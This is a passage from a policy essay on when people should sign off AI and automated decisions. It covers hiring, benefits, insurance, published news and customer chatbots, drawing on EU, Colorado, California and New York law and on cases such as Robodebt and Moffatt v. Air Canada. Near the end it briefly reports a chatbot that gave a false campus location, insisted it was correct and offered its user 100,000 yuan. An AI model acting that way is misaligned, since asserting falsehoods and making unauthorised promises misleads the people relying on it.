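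In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, such a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would loosen the contract exception considerably, because an employer would currently struggle to argue that automation is necessary when a recruiter could read 400 applications in two weeks. The European Parliament and the Council would both have to agree to the change.

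### Colorado's definitions and exclusions

SB 26-189 applies to "consequential decisions", which it defines as those about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Worse prices or terms also count if they are likely to limit someone's access substantially. An approved loan can therefore be an adverse outcome if its rate is much higher than similar borrowers pay.

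The Act excludes advertising, content moderation and low-stakes decisions such as routine scheduling. It also excludes tools that only summarise, translate or organise information for a person to review, as long as they don't score or rank anyone. The scheduling exclusion covers only decisions that don't materially affect compensation, so it may not apply to wrongly dropping an employee from two shifts. The Act gives no figure for what counts as material.

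A broader exclusion covers technology for preventing fraud. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives "Bank ABC closed your checking account" as an example of how to tell a customer about a decision. If the bank closed the account because a model predicted repeated overdrafts, the customer would get that notice and could ask for a review. If the bank closed it because a fraud model flagged her by mistake, she might get neither the notice nor a review. Lawmakers had a reason to keep criminals from learning how banks detect them, but the Act could have done that and still kept a right to human review, because another clause already lets companies withhold information that would compromise fraud prevention.

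Some organisations are outside most of the Act. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Hospitals and other health organisations subject to the federal health privacy law are largely exempt, except as employers.

A company that uses a covered tool must give notice beforehand. If the outcome is adverse, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a "meaningful human review" of the decision. The review is an appeal, and the Act does not require human sign-off.

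The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the factors in the August draft included the size of the harm, whether the company could reverse it, what the evidence could add, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. These are close to the terms of the cost rule, except that the draft presumed a review to be reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The adopted rules keep potential harm, cost, feasibility and the availability of reviewers as factors, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), and a company that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence.

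### Why Colorado cannot yet enforce its law

Colorado's Department of Law adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note from the following week, lists the remaining steps: the Attorney General issues an opinion, the department files the rules with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

The larger obstacle is a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought, and the federal government joined, over the earlier Colorado AI law that SB 26-189 replaced. *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge issued an order delaying enforcement on 27 April, at the request of both sides. The order, which anticipated replacement legislation, gives xAI 28 days after the rules are finally adopted to ask for an injunction. The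 Attorney General may not enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the 28 days run from 19 November, they end on 17 December.

Companies will have duties from 1 January that the state may not be able to enforce for some time. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the Act. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before bringing a case, unless the company violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly.

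### The standard for meaningful human review

All four laws depend in part on whether a person's involvement was real. EU regulators said in 2018 guidelines that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

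Colorado's definition is more detailed. The company must designate a reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision. She must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

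The primary evidence for the job applicant in 11th place is her CV and work samples. A reviewer who reads only the tool's summary of her CV has not met the standard, because any mistake in the summary would mislead the reviewer.

The requirement that reviewers not default to the tool's output is difficult to verify. A reviewer who agrees with the tool 98% of the time may be deferring to it, or the tool may be right that often. The August draft would have required records of the time spent, the evidence available and the reasons for each result. Such records can at least expose the worst cases, such as a reviewer who confirmed 390 rejections in 20 minutes, or about three seconds each.

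The same draft called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not report to the person who had, where feasible. It also barred the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology in the review. Crenshaw complained that the October version was still too prescriptive, since the Act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. This omits the Act's provision on primary evidence and its ban on defaulting to the system's output. Without them, a trained manager could satisfy the law by looking at a score and agreeing with it.

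### Dismissal by machine in California

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, comes closer to a sign-off rule. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. It may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the result.

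The National Law Review (2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily relies" and predicts that the courts will have to settle its meaning. Employers will have a motive to say that they relied on the system only secondarily, but the law counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A violation carries a civil penalty of $500, which a large employer might absorb, though prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

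The final wording on corroboration is weaker than in earlier drafts. When State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, his office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human* (2026) promised "independent verification". In June the bill still required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). By August, his office's announcement of the bill's passage, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human* (2026), mentioned only "verification". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output "or other" relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews.

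The word "or" means that an employer can comply without looking at anything new. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 94 minutes. A manager checks the scanner log, finds 94 idle minutes and confirms the dismissal. This check would have caught an error in the system's addition. But if the scanner's battery had failed while she went on working, the log would be wrong too, and the manager would miss a mistake that a five-minute conversation with her would have revealed.

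The committee's analysis describes a real case in which an employer's system fired a software developer in California because of an error in its data. The system also locked him out of the building and his computer, all without anyone deciding to. He went without pay for the three weeks it took to fix the mistake. A reviewer who checked the termination against the system's own record could well have confirmed it.

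A reviewer can sometimes catch an error using the same data as the system, however. If a system rates a cashier as aggressive based on a video, a manager who watches the video can see that the cashier was shouting a warning. The video is primary evidence of what happened, while a score, a log from a faulty device or another program's classification is only a secondhand account. A better rule would have required the reviewer to examine at least one piece of evidence that could have shown the system was wrong.

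Business groups opposed the June version. A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce argued that it would impose heavy compliance costs and expose even the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits over any misstep. Investigating every written warning might cost more than it saved. But a few hours of investigation is easier to justify for a dismissal, which can cost a worker months of income. The legislature could have kept the stricter duty for dismissals alone.

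It narrowed the bill in other ways too. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the successive versions, shows that lawmakers removed workers' own right to sue under the bill and replaced their right to a copy of their data with a right to a description of it. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and took "deactivation" out of the main duties. One of the committee's examples was a driver whom Uber Eats suspended after a facial recognition check. A driver like him would now have to show that he counts as an employee.

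### Refusals that only a clinician may make

Health insurance has some of the clearest sign-off rules. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI to process requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Colorado's law on AI in health coverage decisions, HB 26-1139, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026).

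California's rule specifies which decision needs a person and what qualification that person must have. A claims manager with 20 years' experience can't sign off, because the question is medical. An insurer can still approve care automatically, so patients with straightforward requests don't have to wait for a doctor to review them.

Reserving a decision for doctors doesn't ensure that they consider it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed rejections of more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California's law is meant to prevent this by requiring the decision to be based on the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

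### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and did not use AI, shows what can happen when a government removes people from decisions without checking the rule that replaces them. A program compared welfare recipients' annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported every two weeks. Where the figures didn't match, it spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

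Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The program would calculate that she had failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits, and demand money back.

Before Robodebt, officers who found a mismatch often obtained payslips from the employer. Under the scheme, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

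Having an officer sign off each debt would have helped only if the officer had looked for payslips. An officer who checked the averaging would have found the arithmetic correct and approved the demand. The fault was in the rule, as with a wrong deadline in a letter template, so the most useful check was a single legal review of the averaging method. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not lawful under existing legislation. Officials went ahead anyway, so a legal review can protect people only if the officials in charge are not free to ignore it.

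Appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government accepted the results for those individuals and did not appeal to a higher court. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients never learned of them, and the department kept sending the same demands for more than two years.

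### Sign-off for everyone, or appeal for those who ask

Reviewing rejections only on appeal saves time. If 5% of the 390 rejected applicants ask for a review, a recruiter spends a little over three hours on 20 files instead of 65 hours on all of them. An appeal can also be a better review. The applicant can point out, for example, that the tool misread her foreign degree, which a recruiter signing off rejections might never notice. Colorado's August draft allowed for this by describing a kind of review that would consider whether new evidence from the person changed the outcome.

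But many errors may go unchallenged. Suppose a benefits office cancels 1,000 payments, 50 of them wrongly, and one in five of those 50 people appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, the office corrects only 10 errors. An officer who signs off each cancellation and catches 60% of the wrong ones prevents 30. The people who don't appeal probably also differ from those who do. Someone who is ill, homeless or unsure of the language may need the payment most and be least able to argue for it.

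People also need to know what to argue against. In a comment on Colorado's rules, Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that a right to review must give people a way to find out the grounds of the decision as well as an invitation to appeal. The August draft went some way towards this by requiring companies to explain what both the tool and the human reviewers had done, rather than merely cite internal standards. But the applicant in 11th place still won't know how she compared with the ten above her, and the employer may have filled the job by the time she complains.

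Whether a decision needs sign-off or only an appeal should usually depend on how soon a mistake would do harm. An employer can reverse a wrong deduction from next month's bonus before it does much damage, so an appeal is enough if the employee gets a clear explanation. Someone who loses her job, her home or her only income suffers at once, and back pay months later won't undo an eviction. These decisions need both sign-off and an appeal, because the signer may lack evidence that only the affected person has. The draft Colorado rules offered a compromise by requiring companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review where possible. Neither approach works very well for the 390 applicants. The employer would do better to check the ranking method before using it, then have the recruiter read a random 20 of the lower-ranked applications before any rejections go out. If she finds two good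 candidates among them, she shouldn't trust the cut-off.

### Whether only adverse decisions need a person

Reviewing only refusals covers the people who bear the loss and usually didn't choose the risk, since those approved get what they asked for. It also reduces the number of reviews. If an insurer approves 90% of requests for treatment, its doctors need to look at only one request in ten. The health coverage laws follow this approach, and Colorado's right to review also arises only after an adverse outcome.

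A rule based only on whether applicants get what they want works less well when an approval can harm someone. A borrower may welcome a loan that she can't afford and lose her house two years later. If an agency approves an unsuitable foster carer, the carer gets what he wanted but the child may be badly harmed. The rule would miss that harm because the child was not the applicant.

When applicants compete for one job, favouring one disadvantages the others. If the tool ranks a weak candidate third because he filled his CV with the right keywords, he takes a better candidate's place on the shortlist of ten. A recruiter who reviewed only the rejected applicants would have no reason to look at his file. The same problem arises with university places, social housing and research grants.

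Reviewing only refusals also skews the results, because staff correct mistakes in only one direction. Say a lender's model wrongly refuses 5% of applicants from one district and wrongly approves 5% from another. If staff review every refusal and no approvals, they may fix the wrongful refusals but will never see the wrongful approvals. The lender will lose money on those approvals and may raise everyone's rates to cover the loss.

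A person should sign off every refusal with severe consequences, because these refusals cause the largest and most easily identified losses to individuals. A person should also sign off approvals that endanger a third party or could ruin the person approved. Where people compete for a fixed number of places, a reviewer should compare applicants on both sides of the cut-off. The system can issue ordinary approvals, such as a routine prescription or a small loan to someone with a steady income, without individual sign-off if a reviewer checks a sample of them.

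## Published content

Published content is output that someone releases under their own name to an audience whose members they could not list in advance. Examples include a storm warning on a weather agency's website and a shop's product page. The category excludes refusal letters and a chatbot's answers to individual customers.

Most errors in published content do each reader little harm, but a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the mistake. Suppose a local news site uses an AI system to write its listings and gives the wrong date for a vaccination clinic. The item has 50,000 readers, of whom 2,000 see the next day's correction. If one in 500 of the other 48,000 turns up on the wrong day and wastes an hour, readers lose 96 hours in total. If the system gets such a date wrong 2% of the time and an editor catches 60% of its errors, a five-minute check saves readers an average of 69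 minutes. Search engines, other websites and screenshots may also preserve the wrong date long after the publisher has corrected its page.

Readers who doubt an article can't ask its author to explain a claim, as they could in a conversation. They have to check other sources, and many don't bother if they recognise the publisher's name. A newspaper that prints an AI system's text therefore gives it credibility that the system hasn't earned.

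### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed the invented titles to real authors, including *Tidewater Dreams* to the novelist Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer had carried the same supplement.

A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to compile the list and admitted he hadn't checked it. He had written it for King Features, which licenses ready-made material to newspapers. Nobody in the Sun-Times newsroom read the supplement before it went out. The paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said it did not usually review such supplements because it had assumed the supplier did.

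The Sun-Times had approved a supplier, which is a form of system approval, but nobody there had approved the list. Searching a library catalogue for 15 titles takes about 15 minutes and no expertise, but only the writer knew that the titles needed checking, and the writer hadn't checked them. King Features said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, but a ban is little help to an editor who can't tell that a writer has broken it.

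### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Organisations can therefore publish such text without human sign-off if they label it. An organisation that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies).

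In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) treats a text as published if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Matters of public interest include politics, health, justice, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development open to public debate. A newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision and an AI-edited report for a listed company's investors both need a label if nobody reviews them, but a fantasy novel does not need one.

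A weather institute can post an AI-generated storm warning at once with a label, or have an official approve it and post it without one. Posting at once makes sense when the storm is ten minutes away. If there is time, an official should check the warning even if the institute is willing to label it, because a label doesn't help a family decide whether to leave home.

Article 50(4) also requires labels on deep fakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. Human review does not remove this duty. That makes sense because an editor can confirm that an article's facts are right, but checking a fabricated recording of a politician does not make it authentic.

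### What counts as review

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a fact check. Editorial control means a responsible editor can, in practice, approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check is not enough, and neither is a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. If one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a person only corrects the grammar, the publisher still has to label it.

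The exception to the labelling duty no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after sign-off. Suppose an editor approves a 900-word article on hospital waiting lists, and an AI tool then cuts it to 100 words for phone screens. The short version needs its own review or a label, because the tool may have dropped the sentence explaining that the figures cover only one region. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* recommends that companies review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors so that the labelling duty stays with whoever makes the decisions. A newspaper that buys supplements would also want its contract to make the supplier disclose any use of AI, because the newspaper can't otherwise know what to check.

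Under the guidelines, a publisher should make public the identity and contact details of the company, person or job title with editorial responsibility, for instance in its website's terms and conditions. It doesn't have to name the individual who approved a text. An article can therefore qualify for the exception without a record of who approved it, although sign-off requires one. The guidelines don't require a log of reviews, but a publisher without one would struggle to prove that a review took place. A useful record would show who checked the text, when they did so, which facts they checked and which version they approved.

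The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) has a separate commitment on human review and editorial control. According to a summary by the law firm Bristows, *The European Commission's Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, regulated media organisations can generally rely on their existing editorial standards and processes. Other organisations must set up review before publication and designate someone to hold editorial responsibility. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the code's and explain any gaps.

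Letting news organisations keep their existing procedures saves them paperwork, but some of those procedures were not designed for AI. An editor who trusts an experienced reporter may check only the surprising claims in her article. In an AI-written article, an error is just as likely to be in an ordinary-looking date or job title, so the editor has to check those too.

### Newsroom rules

Several large news organisations wrote their own rules well before Article 50(4) applied. In August 2023, the Associated Press issued standards telling its journalists to treat any generative AI output as unvetted source material and not to use generative AI tools to create publishable content. The Guardian's principles of June 2023 allow significant AI-generated elements in a piece only with a specific benefit, human oversight and explicit permission from a senior editor. The New York Times' principles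 of 2024 require any use of generative AI to start from facts its journalists have vetted, and require editors to review the result.

The Times' rule requires one check before the AI system writes and another after. If Buscaglia had started with a publisher's catalogue and asked an AI system only to write the blurbs, the list would probably have contained no invented books. An editor would still have needed to read the blurbs, because an AI system can describe a real book wrongly. The Guardian's rule adds a senior editor's decision about whether to use AI at all. If she gives permission before the text exists, she has approved only the use of AI, and someone else must still sign off the text.

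These rules are addressed to an organisation's own journalists, so a similar rule would have stopped the reading list only if the Sun-Times had also applied it to material it bought. News organisations can also change or ignore their own rules, as Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, says in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). He calls newsroom guidelines unenforceable and argues for a law.

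### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature considered requiring sign-off for AI-generated news and then dropped the idea. The bill, as the State Senate first printed it in July 2025, would have required a worker with authority to approve, deny or modify AI-generated news content to review it before publication. The final version, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), requires only a label on news that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". A court could fine a publisher $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, and could order it to stop.

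The New York bill exempts anything eligible for copyright. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office considers that writing a prompt does not generally make someone an author. If an editor checks every fact in an AI-written article and publishes it unchanged, she has reviewed it but written none of it, so New York would probably require a label and the EU would not. If she rewrites and rearranges much of the article without checking any facts, New York would probably exempt it, while the EU would require a label if the subject were of public interest. The EU's test is better for accuracy, while New York's comes closer to testing whether a person did the writing.

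The exemption may also leave the law with little practical effect. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* predicts this because nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible for copyright. The association still opposes the bill, partly because a station could be liable for accurate stories, and for stories from outside suppliers that it did not know were AI-generated. A duty to label seems harsh on a station that had no way of knowing, but a station that reviewed the stories it bought would at least have asked whether they were AI-generated.

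The FAIR News Act passed the New York Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to Whittaker's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto it, and it would take effect 60 days after she signed. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that output may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that she found that bill too broad, because it also covered artistic content, and possibly unconstitutional.

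That veto is weak evidence of what she will do with the FAIR News Act, which covers only news. But the constitutional objection may be stronger for this bill, because the First Amendment gives editorial decisions more protection than it gives commercial speech. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the bill would force news organisations to carry the government's message, and that officials could misuse the power to seek court orders against them. Compulsory review before publication would have interfered even more with how newsrooms work.

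### Drafts, translations and product descriptions

An internal draft is not published content, and the Commission's guidelines exclude even articles on a company's internal network. Sign-off can usually wait until someone decides to release the text. But an AI-written notice that gives 100,000 employees the wrong deadline for choosing health insurance would do far more harm than most blog posts. A company should have someone approve a notice that reaches so many people, even if it doesn't legally count as published content.

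A machine translation is a new text, so the editor who approved the original has not approved the translation. The Commission lists the AI translation of a human-written article as eligible for the labelling exception if a person has reviewed the translation, which implies that an unreviewed one needs a label. The reviewer has to read both languages. If the system drops the "not" from "patients should not stop taking the tablets", the translation may still be fluent, and an editor who reads only the translation could easily miss the error.

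Suppose a retailer generates 5,000 product descriptions. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 167 hours. The guidelines exclude product descriptions from Article 50(4) unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability, and the same distinction can help decide which descriptions need sign-off. If 300 make such a claim, such as that a toy is suitable for children under three, a person can check those in 25 hours at five minutes each. For the rest, a program can check sizes and prices against the retailer's database, and someone can read a sample before the pages go live.

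The retailer also has to look for faults that many descriptions share. The AP has published automated reports on company earnings since 2014, most without an editor reading them. In July 2015 one report stated that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when it had more than doubled. The program had not allowed for Netflix splitting each share into seven. As with a faulty letter template, one test of the program on past share splits could have prevented the same mistake for every company.

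### A new summary for each reader

Human sign-off requires a fixed text to review, which some AI systems never produce. In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software combined several BBC News notifications into a summary falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. BBC editors had approved the original headlines, but Apple's system rewrote them on users' phones and displayed the result under the BBC's name. No one at the BBC or Apple saw the summary before users did, so the BBC had no chance to refuse it.

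After the BBC complained, Apple promised to label AI summaries more clearly. It made more errors and suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. Later that year it brought them back as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. With clearer labelling, readers would have known that Apple's software wrote the sentence about Mangione, but they still could not have known from the label that it was false.

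Chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested how well chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a common set of questions in 14 languages. They graded about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated fact from opinion.

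"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31% of answers, for example because a cited article did not support the claim, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The BBC ran an earlier round alone, published in February 2025, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. In the second round, the figure for the answers the BBC evaluated was 37%.

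The journalists asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Most users don't do this, and it may have produced more sourcing errors. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, from models that the companies have since replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's assistants perform. The method is still useful, because any company offering such summaries could repeat this kind of sampling every month.

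Under the Commission's guidelines, a chatbot's news summary that only one user can see is not published, so Article 50(4) does not apply to it, whereas a summary on a newspaper's public website is published. The distinction is harder to apply if the newspaper's site writes a new summary of the same article for each of 100,000 readers. Each version has an audience of one, so the newspaper could argue that it has published none of them. Yet a misleading sentence in the article could distort thousands of the summaries, all of which would carry the newspaper's name.

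The newspaper can avoid the problem by generating fewer texts. An editor could approve a short summary, a long one and one in simple language, and readers could choose between them. This gives up some personalisation, but few readers need their own version of a story about the council's decision. If the newspaper generates a new text each time, it can only approve the system, test samples and make errors easy to report.

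### Labelling compared with review

A label is easy to add, but it leaves the error in place and makes readers do the checking. If all 50,000 readers of the clinic listing spent a minute confirming the date, they would spend more than 800 hours on what an editor could do in five minutes. Accurate and inaccurate articles also get the same label. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, objects that publishers would have to label accurate AI-generated stories as though they lacked credibility. A Gallup survey cited in Straight Arrow News' *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* gives her some support. More than a third of respondents would trust information less if a news outlet disclosed that AI had helped write it, while 7% would trust it more.

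That loss of trust gives EU publishers a commercial reason to review their articles, since reviewed articles don't need the label, but also a reason to claim reviews that never took place. Readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a person, written by AI and carefully checked, or written by AI for a publisher that ignores the law. Sites that invent their authors are also unlikely to label their articles honestly. Straight Arrow News describes an AI content farm that published an article by an author who probably doesn't exist, which reported the FAIR News Act as already in force two days after its sponsor introduced it.

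A person should review any text whose errors could hurt readers, such as a storm warning or an article about medication, even if the publisher labels it as AI-generated. A label and a quick way to report mistakes are enough when errors would do little harm, as in a summary of football results.

AI-written opinion and personal pieces should be labelled as such even after a thorough review. An editor can confirm every fact in an AI-written column about grief, but readers will still wrongly assume that the writer has lost someone. The EU's labelling exception covers opinions as well as facts, so a publisher can review such a column and put its own name to it without telling readers that AI wrote it.

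## Customer reliance

Reliance means acting on a statement because of who made it, and bearing the loss if it is wrong. A woman who reads on an airline's website that it gives refunds to bereaved passengers will probably buy a ticket without checking, whereas she would probably check if a stranger on a train told her the same thing. Customer reliance covers a chatbot's answers to individual customers and work that clients pay for, such as a consultant's report.

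A company can't tell from a question whether the customer will act on the answer. Suppose two policyholders ask the home insurer's chatbot whether their policies cover frozen pipes, and both get a wrong "yes". One asked out of curiosity in July and does nothing. The other is leaving for three weeks in January and decides not to pay a plumber £150 to drain the system. The company therefore has to judge from the topic how likely customers are to act on an answer and how much they could lose if it's wrong.

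### Information, advice and commitments

Customers rely on information, advice and commitments. Information reports a fact, such as that a policy covers frozen pipes, which anyone with the policy can check. Advice recommends an action, such as buying extra cover for an old house. It can be wrong even if every fact in it is right, because it depends on the customer's circumstances, and a reviewer knows only those the customer has mentioned. A commitment promises that the company will do something, such as pay a plumber's bill of up to £500. If a commitment was made by mistake, the company can put this right by honouring it and bearing the loss.

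A company can usually approve information once, in advance, because the same facts apply to every customer. Advice on a large purchase and commitments above a set amount are better candidates for individual sign-off. But customers don't distinguish information from commitments in this way. For example, a passenger who is told that they can claim a refund within 90 days will reasonably treat this information about a policy as a promise.

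### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline accepts no such claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied for the reduced fare within a week and was still arguing with the airline three months later.

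The tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care because of their ordinary relationship as company and consumer, so most companies with a customer chatbot would probably owe one too. The chatbot's statement was untrue, and an Air Canada employee had admitted in an email that it was misleading.

The third element was a lack of reasonable care. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but it didn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. It also didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the ruling is a poor guide to how much testing would have been enough. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot every month on its 50 most common policy questions would have had a much better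 argument.

Moffatt's reliance was reasonable for much the same reason, since a customer can't know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't. On loss, the tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute if it meant paying full fare. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees. On the decision's own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88, but the tribunal member made two C$10 addition errors, both of which reduced the award. A spreadsheet would have caught these errors, but a second person reviewing the decision's reasoning might well have missed them.

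Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing AI systems with hired writers. If a company hired people to write its summaries, it would be liable for their mistakes, so it should be liable when it uses an AI system for the same work.

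One of Air Canada's defences was that its contract terms excluded liability. This defence failed because the airline never produced the terms, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could be effective.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

German courts have gone further than the Canadian tribunal. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as medical specialists. Two of the three titles in the chatbot's answers don't exist, and each answer ended by offering an appointment. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment online.

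The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers didn't reflect any human decision. It said a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own web pages, which contained no false titles. The court replied that the clinic had decided to use the chatbot and controlled its limits. The clinic demonstrated that control after the complaint, when it added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". It should have made these changes before launch, because they were easy and people were obviously going to ask about specialists. The clinic faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the court's order.

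A misleading statement breaks German unfair competition law if it could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made, so nobody had to show that a patient relied on the false titles. A company can therefore lose such a case even if its answers harmed no one. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice and did not decide how the law applies when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

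Two weeks later, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court treated a summary as Google's own content because it was new text, unlike a list of links. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court rejected the idea that users have a duty to verify. The victims were publishers rather than customers, but the reasoning about readers also applies to customers. Vetrugno also lists two rulings from September 2025, in which a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a search company could be liable for such summaries and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication.

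A Chinese court reached a different result. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a man who was using a general-purpose chatbot to research universities. The chatbot gave the wrong location for a campus, insisted it was right, and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that this was not a legally binding promise by the developer. The two results can be reconciled because an airline knows its own refund rules and publishes them for customers to act on, whereas nobody could sensibly believe that a software company had decided to offer money over the location of a campus.

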